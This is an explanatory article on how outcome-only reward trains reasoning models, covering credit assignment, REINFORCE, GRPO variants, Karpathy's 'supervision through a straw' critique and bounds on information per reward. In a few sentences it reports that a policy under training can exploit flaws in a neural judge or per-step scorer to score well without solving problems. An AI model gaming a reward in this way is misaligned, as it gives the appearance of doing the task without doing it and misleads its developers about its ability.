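# Sparse and delayed reward in training reasoning models, and the "supervision through a straw" critique

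## How a reasoning model is trained on right and wrong answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties for what it did. In the most common setup, the model works through a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the only feedback is a 1 if the answer is right or a 0 if it is wrong. The working can run to thousands of words, so this one number has to shape a great many choices. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw".

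### Tokens, rollouts and rewards

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added to the end. The process stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches its length limit. The policy is the model, which turns each state into probabilities for the next token.

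Researchers call the steps a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. The model generates these steps token by token, just as it generates the answer, and often only a pair of markers separates the two. The prompt template for DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the model put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

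A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same policy produces different rollouts on the same problem, some of which may end in the right answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, puts the length of a rollout at about 500 tokens for a school-level word problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on one such competition. When the model also uses tools, for example to edit and test software, a rollout includes the tool calls and routinely exceeds 100,000 tokens.

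An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result of a rollout. For mathematics, the checker can be simple. The grader in the evaluation appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) finds the final answer in the box where the model must put it, rounds numbers if needed, parses algebraic expressions with a standard software library and compares the result with the known answer. For programming, the checker can run the code against tests. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using only rules of this kind and a rule that rewarded the required format. The company avoided using a second neural network as the judge because a policy under heavy training can find ways to score well with such a judge without solving the problem. This setup is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

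Outcome reward on a chain of thought is both sparse and delayed. A reward is sparse when it is zero or absent at almost every step, and delayed when it arrives long after the actions that caused it. Either can occur without the other. Someone adjusting a shower at the end of a long pipe gets feedback that is delayed but not sparse, because they feel the temperature every second, but the warmth they feel now results from a turn of the tap half a minute ago. A prospector who digs a thousand holes and finds gold in one gets rewards that are sparse but not delayed, because each hole shows at once whether it contains gold. In a chain of thought, the model gets no reward until the rollout ends, and the score may depend entirely on a step twenty thousand tokens earlier.

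### The credit-assignment problem

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a rollout caused its success or failure. Suppose a chess player loses on move 60. The decisive mistake may have been a pawn move at move 23, and much of what followed may have been the best defence available. Or the position may have been fine until move 58. The game is lost either way, so a learner that has only the list of moves and the result still has to work out which moves to avoid next time.

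The name goes back to Marvin Minsky's 1961 paper "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". Minsky's examples were chess, checkers and writing computer programs. Each has a definite criterion of success, but every success or failure results from a vast number of internal decisions, and a learning machine must somehow divide the credit among them. He quoted Allen Newell, another founder of AI, who thought it extremely doubtful that a win, loss or draw held enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. Newell's remedy, which Minsky endorsed, was to break the problem into subgoals and reinforce whatever achieved each one.

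Minsky also considered the simplest answer, which is to divide credit equally, so that each decision in a task of a million decisions gets one-millionth of the credit. He accepted that this works in special cases where the reinforced elements are sufficiently independent of one another, but thought that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. As a caution, he cited a program by a researcher named Friedberg that tried to learn to write programs. It generated 64 random instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran them on a small task such as combining two bits, and after each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky thought the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that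 function together, so reinforcing single instructions could not be expected to work well. Besides subgoals, he recommended training on a graded sequence of problems, each within reach of what the machine had learned from the one before.

The chess case is hard because the reward is delayed. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who began developing modern reinforcement learning in the late 1970s and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it, worked on this problem. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with the two in Communications of the ACM, Barto explains that a system takes an action, the consequences come much later, and credit still has to be assigned. Their solution used predictions of later reward in place of the reward itself. The dominant method for training reasoning models today comes from another branch of the field and doesn't need such predictions.

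### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the average reward that the policy earns. Call this average $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities. A policy-gradient method estimates which small change in the weights would raise $J$ fastest, makes a small change in that direction, and starts again with fresh rollouts. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for most of the algorithms now in use, that direction is

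$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The state $s_t$ consists of the prompt and all tokens before step $t$, and $a_t$ is the token sampled at that step. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that token. $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely in that state. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the token turned out than the policy's average from the same state. The update makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of $A_t$ sets how strongly. The sum runs over all tokens in the rollout, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the rollouts that the policy might produce.

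The formula uses a logarithm for two reasons. First, the average reward is a sum over every possible rollout of its probability times its reward, and there are too many rollouts to list. But the gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so the gradient of the average reward is the average of reward times $\nabla_\theta \log p$, which a trainer can estimate by sampling rollouts. Second, the probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into the sum in the formula, with one term per token. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the checker can be any program that returns a number.

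This derivation multiplies each term by the total reward of the rollout. This is the core of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The name is an acronym that describes the update, which is the product of three factors: a step size, the reward minus an offset, and the gradient of the log-probability.

The offset, called the baseline, reduces noise. For example, a model might have one choice to make, between the words A and B, with one adjustable weight that sets the odds, now at fifty-fifty. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A earns a reward of 11 and B earns 10, then without a baseline, a draw of A pushes the weight by +5.5 and a draw of B pushes it by −5. The average push of +0.25 correctly favors A, but the swings are so large that it would take a great many draws to detect. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from each reward gives advantages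 of +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a draw of either word pushes the weight by +0.25. The average push is the same as before, but it no longer varies between draws.

In a real model, a baseline removes only part of the noise, but it still leaves the average push unchanged, provided that it does not depend on the token drawn. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising some lowers others, and the gradient of the log-probability averages to exactly zero over the tokens the policy might draw. The average is still zero when the gradient is multiplied by a baseline that is the same for every token, so subtracting the baseline does not change the average push. Lambert notes that reducing the noise matters more when rewards are sparse, because the scores are then zeros and ones instead of values that cluster closely together.

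### One GRPO update

The remaining choice is the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before reasoning models, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward from each point in the rollout, and uses that prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses less compute. It samples a group of rollouts on the same problem and takes their average reward as the baseline. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a trained reward model. Researchers now usually sample 8 or 16 and score them with an automatic checker. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call GRPO the workhorse of the field.

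In an example update, the policy produces eight rollouts on one mathematics problem, and the checker finds two of them correct. The correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each correct rollout an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and these advantages sum to zero over the group. Every token in a rollout, from first to last, receives that rollout's advantage. The optimiser then makes each token of the correct rollouts somewhat more likely given the tokens before it, and each token of the wrong ones somewhat less likely.

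The baseline is not quite independent of the rollout being judged, because the mean includes that rollout's reward. A stricter version compares each rollout only with the other seven. A correct rollout then has a baseline of 1/7 and an advantage of 6/7, about 0.86, and a wrong one has an advantage of −2/7, about −0.29. Both advantages are the earlier figures times 8/7. Bay and Yearick prove that the two versions always differ by such a constant factor, which amounts to a slightly different step size.

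The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. With $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is 0.433 for two out of eight. Dividing by this turns an advantage of +0.75 into about +1.73 and one of −0.25 into about −0.58. The table gives the same calculation for other groups of eight.

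| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage, correct / wrong | Standard deviation | After division, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none / 0 | 0 | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 / none | 0 | no update |

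Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. Bay and Yearick show that the update from one problem always points from the average wrong rollout towards the average correct one, and that its strength is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to the square of the standard deviation without it. Other things being equal, a problem with one success in eight therefore produces an update about 66% as strong as that of an evenly split problem if the division is used, and about 44% as strong if it isn't. Liu and colleagues regard the extra weight on very hard and very easy problems as a bias, and drop the division in a variant they call Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Lambert points out that a rare success on a hard problem then counts for less, and that such successes may be valuable.

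Dr. GRPO also drops a second division, by the number of tokens in each rollout. In the original method, this division gives a token in a long rollout less effect than a token in a short one, even when their advantages are equal. Each token in a wrong rollout of 10,000 tokens is pushed down a tenth as hard as it would be in one of 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours long wrong answers and may explain part of the growth in response length during training. Most versions also contain a clip, which stops the optimiser from pushing a token further once its probability has moved a set distance in the desired direction. None of these details gives different advantages to different tokens of the same rollout.

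When all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the group gives no update. This happens when the problem is too easy or too hard. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rewards in a group match is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, that is under 1% when the policy solves the problem half the time, about 10% when it solves it a quarter of the time, and about 66% when it solves it one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. Some training systems discard such groups and sample others.

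*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports this effect on hard problems in actual training runs, which also used groups of eight. The hard problems yielded a usable update at an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for the easy ones. If the policy never reaches a correct answer to a problem, GRPO gets no learning signal from that problem, however many wrong attempts it samples.

### The contrast with pretraining

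Before reinforcement learning begins, the model is pretrained to predict the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the optimiser raises the probability of the token that actually came next at the expense of the others. A passage of 20,000 tokens therefore provides about 20,000 training targets.

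The pretraining update has the same form as the policy gradient. It sums $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over tokens, with every advantage set to 1 and existing text in place of the rollout. The feedback differs, however. In the Communications of the ACM interview, Sutton distinguishes instructive feedback, which specifies what the learner should have done, from evaluative feedback, which only rates what the learner did. Pretraining gives instructive feedback at every position, because the text contains the token the model should have predicted. Outcome reward is evaluative. It rates the rollout the policy produced without identifying a better token at any point, and a rollout of 20,000 tokens receives only one rating, at the end.

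## The critique that every step gets the same credit

### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy criticized this arrangement in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had asked how reinforcement learning compares with the way people learn from experience. He gave the example of a founder who finds out after ten years whether her business succeeded. She has gained a lot of wisdom, he said, but not because everything she did in those years became slightly more or less likely. Karpathy replied that people do something different, and that reinforcement learning is "terrible".

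Karpathy's example was a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model makes a hundred or so attempts in parallel, many of them full of false starts. Three reach the right answer and 97 do not, and training makes every token of the three more likely. In GRPO, before any division by the standard deviation, each of those tokens would get an advantage of +0.97 and each token of a wrong attempt −0.03. Karpathy objected that this almost assumes that every piece of a successful attempt was the right thing to do. A model can go down several wrong alleys before it reaches the answer, and the update reinforces those too. He described this as supervision through a straw because a minute of work produces one number, which the optimiser spreads across the whole attempt. He added that other people would say the estimator has high variance, but he called it noise.

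In his view, people would never learn this way. They don't make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and once they find a solution, they review how well each part of it went. He knew of no equivalent in the language models of the time, although he had seen papers on attempts to build one. He did not see having a second model score each step as an easy fix, because the model being trained learns to exploit flaws in the scoring.

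In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Karpathy's comparison with people. He thinks humans do use reinforcement learning on intellectual tasks, because he predicts others and himself better when he assumes so. Both men offer only impressions, and whether the training method works does not depend on who is right.

Karpathy conceded that everything before reinforcement learning was "much worse", because it only trained models to imitate people. When answers can be checked, a model can improve without an expert solution to copy, and it can find solutions that a person might never come up with. Mowshowitz compared this verdict to the saying that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others. Two months later, in a review of 2025 that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy called training on verifiable rewards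 the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model, and credited it with teaching models to break problems into intermediate calculations. He thinks the method works but is wasteful, and that something much better must exist.

### Noise and bias

The problem is noise in the exact sense of the word, meaning that estimates scatter around the right value. A biased estimate centres on the wrong value. If a bathroom scale reads a kilo high one day and a kilo low the next, the average of a month's readings gives the right weight. If it always reads two kilos high, taking more readings only makes the wrong figure look more certain.

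The plain policy gradient is noisy but unbiased. Averaged over all the rollouts the policy might produce, it points exactly in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, even though every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A token's average update depends on how often the policy succeeds after it, compared with how often it succeeds after the alternatives at the same point. Luck earlier in the rollout affects all the alternatives equally, so it cancels as a baseline does, and luck later in the rollout averages out.

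Suppose that partway through a solution the model can either continue directly or first try a substitution that leads nowhere, and that it solves the problem 20% of the time either way. With a baseline of 0.2, the detour gets a credit of +0.8 when the rollout succeeds and −0.2 when it fails, so its average credit is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. Karpathy is right that a successful rollout reinforces its own detours, but the same detours also appear in failed rollouts, four times as often in this example, and there the optimiser makes them less likely. If the detour does harm, for instance by using up tokens the model needs to finish within its length limit, the success rate after it falls below 20% and its average credit becomes negative.

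In any real run, the updates for and against a useless detour do not cancel exactly, so the policy drifts at random in every respect that does not affect the answer. A habit that happened to occur in a few lucky rollouts becomes somewhat more common, and the reward does not reverse the change because the habit makes no difference to success.

The same reasoning applies to good steps in rollouts that fail. *InT* (2026) locates the first error in a set of wrong rollouts and finds these errors at many different points, often after a long stretch of correct steps. The optimiser makes those correct steps less likely too. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a model that recovers from a failed call to a software tool by making a better call. In rollouts with a wrong final answer, the total credit on the recovery calls is always negative, even if the recovery succeeded, because every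 token in a failed rollout gets a negative advantage. But recoveries also occur in rollouts that end in the right answer, and if recovering raises the chance of success, the positive credit outweighs the negative over enough rollouts.

### A good idea that fails by chance

How many rollouts are enough depends on the step. The table covers four steps a model might take on a problem where its usual approach succeeds 20% of the time. Each appears in 10% of rollouts. The baseline is the overall pass rate, as it would be in a very large group. The last column gives how many times a step must appear before its average push is twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling a real effect from chance.

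| What the model does | Success rate | Baseline | True advantage | Share of uses pushed down | Appearances needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless detour | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 80% | no effect to detect |
| Good idea | 30% | 0.21 | +0.09 | 70% | about 100 |
| Good method, badly executed | 5% | 0.185 | −0.135 | 95% | about 10 |
| Flawed shortcut | 40% | 0.22 | +0.18 | 60% | about 30 |

The model uses the good idea in 10% of rollouts and succeeds in 30% of those, compared with 20% of the rest, so its overall pass rate on the problem is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.21. The idea's true advantage is therefore 0.30 − 0.21 = +0.09. But each rollout that uses the idea gets +0.79 if it succeeds and −0.21 if it fails. Because 70% of these rollouts fail, most of their updates discourage the better approach. The average is still correct, since 0.3 × 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.09.

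The reward for one use of the idea has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46. After $n$ uses, the standard error of the average is $0.46/\sqrt{n}$, so 0.09 is two standard errors when $n$ is about 100. Because the idea appears in one rollout in ten, 100 uses take about 1,000 rollouts, or 125 groups of eight. A single group of eight has a 43% chance of not containing the idea.

This calculation assumes the policy stays fixed while evidence accumulates. In practice the optimiser updates the policy after every batch, so early bad luck makes the idea rarer and slows later evidence about it. But if a habit helps on many problems, they all provide evidence about it, so the thousand rollouts need not all come from one problem.

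The number of appearances needed also depends steeply on how good the idea is. It would be about 370 if the idea succeeded 25% of the time instead of 30%, but a handful would be enough if it succeeded 80% of the time. Outcome reward therefore identifies decisive improvements quickly and small ones slowly, and a long solution may contain many small ones.

### Where more sampling does not help

In the last two rows of the table, the average update goes in the wrong direction, and the model learns the wrong lesson faster than the good idea.

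An expert would solve a certain geometry problem with complex numbers. The model occasionally tries this but gets the algebra wrong 19 times in 20, while its usual clumsy approach works one time in five. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of an advantage, under which the current policy completes the rest of the solution. Choosing complex numbers lowers this model's current chance of success, so the method's advantage is negative. That estimate is accurate, but it doesn't measure how well the method would work after practice.

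The method can still survive, but only if its success rate overtakes that of the usual approach before the model stops using it. The rare successes reinforce whatever the model did right in the algebra, so its execution improves each time it tries, but the optimiser also makes each try less likely. Minsky's graded sequence of problems would help, because the model might already manage the algebra on an easier problem, and the method would then earn reward at once.

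A flawed shortcut poses the opposite problem. A model might work out the first few cases of a problem, spot a pattern and assume without proof that it continues. If the pattern usually continues, this shortcut can reach the right answer more often than a careful derivation in which the model makes slips. In the table, the shortcut succeeds 40% of the time and careful work 20%, so the shortcut has a true advantage of +0.18.

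*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) states the condition that separates this case from the benign one. Let $p_c$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. The baseline is $p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$, and subtracting it gives the average advantages before any division by the standard deviation:

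$$\text{correct reasoning: } (1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta) \qquad\qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } -p_c(\alpha-\beta)$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely, even when it is rare at first. The paper proves this for groups large enough to give stable estimates. It assumes that $\alpha$ is larger because pretraining has given models a strong sense of logic, and it predicts that the gap will widen during training. For the shortcut, however, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.4, so both signs flip and GRPO trains the model to skip the derivation. How often this happens in real training is an empirical question.

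Neither failure comes from giving every step the same credit. Even a trainer who knew the exact advantage of each token would make the botched method less likely and the shortcut more likely, because the method's advantage is negative and the shortcut's is positive. Finer credit assignment reduces noise, but fixing these two failures requires rewarding something other than the current policy's chance of reaching the right answer.

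### Why the noise grows with length

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes the REINFORCE update from one rollout as a product, $R \times S$, where $R$ is the final reward and $S$ is the sum, over all tokens, of the gradient of the log-probability. Each token is sampled at random, so each term of the sum points partly in a random direction. $S$ therefore behaves like a random walk, and its variance grows with the number of steps. Because $R$ multiplies the whole sum, if a single step decided the outcome, that step's term contains the signal and all the other terms contribute only noise.

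In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured this growth. They had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answer one mathematics question 128 times. For each response, they calculated the gradient for the attention weights in the model's last layer and its squared distance from the average of all 128 gradients. This squared distance rose in proportion to the length of the response. If the useful signal stays the same size, responses of 20,000 tokens therefore require 40 times as many samples as responses of 500 tokens for the same precision.

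Counting tokens can exaggerate the problem, because some tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are nearly certain. Li and colleagues approximate the noise from a token using only the model's output probabilities. Averaged over the tokens the model could draw, this estimate equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. An even choice between two tokens contributes 0.5, and a choice at 99% to 1% contributes about 0.02. The noise therefore depends on how many tokens are uncertain, and a longer chain of thought usually contains more of them.

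Failed rollouts also tend to be longer than successful ones, by an average of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens in earlier studies that *InT* cites. The noisiest rollouts therefore provide the least guidance, because a negative advantage discourages what the model did without indicating what it should have done.

Noise of this kind can destabilize a training run. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the usual group average as the baseline, the model improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly surged and its test scores fell. Their remedy is a separate baseline for each position in the rollout, which gives more weight to rollouts that have accumulated more noise by that point. With four rollouts per problem, this method matched the performance of groups of 32 rollouts and used over 65% fewer tokens in training. The feedback was still one number per rollout, so a good part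 of the noise comes from how the trainer uses that number, although a better baseline can't identify the decisive step.

### Biases that GRPO adds

The averaging argument holds for the plain policy gradient. GRPO's original form differs from that gradient because it divides by rollout length and by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Dividing by length breaks the cancellation that protects against useless detours. Once the model is certain to fail, the true advantage of rambling on instead of giving up is zero. But the division reduces the penalty on each token of a long failure, so rambling becomes more common. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. They also trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with and without GRPO's two divisions. Responses kept getting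 longer with the divisions, even as the gains in reward slowed. Removing the divisions made responses grow much less and made wrong answers on test problems substantially shorter.

Dividing by length also reduces noise relative to the size of the update, because it gives less weight to long rollouts, which are the noisiest. By the formulas of He and colleagues, in a group with one rollout of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000, the relative noise is about 1.7 times as high without the division. They propose a compromise called VL Norm, which also weights rollouts inversely to length but rescales the weights to a fixed total. This stops updates from shrinking as responses grow during training, and they describe the method as unbiased. But their proof assumes that a rollout's length is unrelated to the direction of its gradient. VL Norm still penalizes a long wrong answer less than a short one,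 which is the bias that Liu and colleagues objected to.

Dividing by the standard deviation is milder, because it only changes how much each problem counts. Bay and Yearick show that, with large groups, the optimiser then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average pass rate $p$. The slope of that curve is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a gain of one percentage point counts about 2.3 times as much on a problem the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. On the Big-Math problems, the division raises the share of the total weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

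*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the formula therefore gives the most weight to problems that are almost decided. Single advantages are largest on those problems, but a problem's whole update is still largest when its group is evenly split between right and wrong answers. The extra weight can help. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, GRPO made progress on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

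Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe another distortion, which appears when trainers ignore groups whose rewards are all the same. On a problem with a 5% pass rate, the remaining groups of eight have an average success rate of about 15%, because each contains at least one success. Their baseline is therefore too high, and correct answers to hard problems get too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. However, this bias in the individual advantages does not turn the update in a wrong direction. The ignored groups would have contributed nothing anyway, so for mean-centred advantages, leaving them out only rescales the average update on that problem.

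All these biases may matter less than the attention to them suggests. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems for 80 steps, changing one detail at a time. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526. Dropping both divisions gave 0.529 in one run and 0.544 in another, but these gains were no larger than the differences between runs that varied only in random seed. However, 80 steps is a short run, and a bias towards long wrong answers has more time to build up in a longer one.

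## How much information one reward carries

A better baseline makes an update less noisy, but it can't add information to the reward. This information is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. In general, learning that an event with probability $p$ has happened gives $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an event with a 1 in 1,024 chance gives ten bits.

### A label and a grade

Patel has restated the straw complaint in these terms. His example is a model learning to finish the phrase "The sky is". Suppose it gives the correct next word, "blue", a probability of $p$. In pretraining, the text contains the right word, and seeing it gives the model $-\log_2 p$ bits. In reinforcement learning, the model guesses a word and finds out only whether the guess was right. The most it can learn from that, on average, is the binary entropy of its pass rate:

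$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The first term is the information from a pass multiplied by the probability of a pass, and the second is the same product for a fail.

| Pass rate | Bits from the correct label | Bits from pass or fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | about 80 |
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | about 92,000 |

The last row roughly corresponds to an untrained model choosing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Nearly all its guesses fail, and a failure that was almost certain carries almost no information.

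Patel plots the pass rate on a logarithmic scale rather than an ordinary one, on which pass rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the width and the two methods look comparable. He reasons from scaling laws, the observed regularities between computing power and performance, that each tenfold gain in pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then take as much compute as going from 1 in 10 to certainty. On the logarithmic scale, three-fifths of the distance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 lies below 1%, where a grade carries less than a tenth of a bit. Patel therefore thinks reinforcement learning needs pretraining to raise the pass rate first, and then problems that get harder as the model improves, much as Minsky recommended.

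The choice of scale is debatable. Scaling laws describe prediction error, not pass rates, and for an already good model, going from 90% to 99% may take as much compute as going from 99% to 99.9%. A scale built on that assumption would give more room to high pass rates. But a grade carries little information there too, since a pass rate of 99% also yields only 0.081 bits, so the useful range would still be in the middle.

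Patel's comparison of the formulas also has a flaw. Above a pass rate of 0.5, they imply that a grade carries more information than a label. At a pass rate of 0.8, for example, they give 0.72 bits for a grade and 0.32 for a label. This can't be right, because anyone who knows the correct answer can grade the guess. The label formula covers only the case where the correct answer is the one with probability $p$, while the grade formula averages over passes and fails. If the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, proper averaging for both gives 1.49 bits for a label and 0.91 for a grade. Correcting the flaw makes Patel's case slightly stronger.

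However, much of the gap is in the compute needed to get the information. At a pass rate of 1%, a policy needs 100 attempts on average to get one success, and 100 grades carry about 8 bits, slightly more than the label. At 1 in 100,000, it needs 100,000 attempts, whose grades carry about 18 bits against the label's 16.6. Repeated guessing therefore yields as much information as a label, but the trainer has to generate all the failed attempts too. The compute this takes is tolerable when each attempt is a single word, but very large when each is a rollout of 20,000 tokens.

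### Ord's estimate per token

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the information per token in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once a model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 once it can also use the context. Ord takes 3 bits per token as typical for most of pretraining.

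For reinforcement learning, Ord assumed rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, based on DeepSeek-R1, and a single pass/fail reward. That gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. Agent tasks can be even longer. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined. Ord guessed that about a million of these were output, which would mean less than 1 bit per million tokens. He summarises the loss as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. If anything, the comparison understates reinforcement learning's disadvantage, because a model must write a rollout one token at a time, which is slower and more expensive than processing existing text in parallel.

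Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a higher limit does not guarantee that a model learns more. The reward carries a full bit per rollout only when the pass rate is 50%. Partial credit could raise the limit, because a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters.

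Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning could produce such large gains in mathematics and programming, despite the little information in each reward, because those gains are narrow. DeepMind's early agents went far beyond human level at Go and many Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually impeded learning another, and the Go system could not have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, from Ming dynasty politics to fashion advice, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 turned out to have abilities that their developers had not known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes over, with gains concentrated in the areas that developers chose to train. He does not test this hypothesis. In his later essay *How well does RL scale?*, he examines how performance grows with the amount of training.

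### How small can the update be?

If a training run delivers so few bits, the resulting change to the model should fit into very few numbers. John Schulman and his colleagues tested this in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix $W$, the adapter contains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds a multiple of their product to $W$. The rank is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, so at rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. A rank-1 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has about 3 million weights.

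If the reward is pass or fail, the update from one rollout carries at most one bit of information about the grade, however many billions of weights it changes. Schulman's argument for this limit uses the data processing inequality, the theorem that no calculation on a message can add information about its source. The REINFORCE update multiplies the advantage by $S$, the sum of gradients over the rollout's tokens. Anyone with the model and the text can calculate $S$ without knowing how the checker graded the rollout, so all the information about the grade is in the advantage.

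The group's own run on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the whole run delivered at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts and at most 5.3 million bits. The limit is lower when each problem has one right answer, because rollouts that end in the same answer must get the same grade. Given the text of 32 rollouts, there are then at most 33 possible results, because either all are wrong or one of up to 32 distinct answers is right. That is about 5 bits per problem, or about 50,000 bits for the MATH run.

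The experiments fit the prediction. On MATH and on school-level word problems, training rank-1 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, adapters of different sizes and full training progressed almost identically. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict the tokens of example answers, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded what they could hold.

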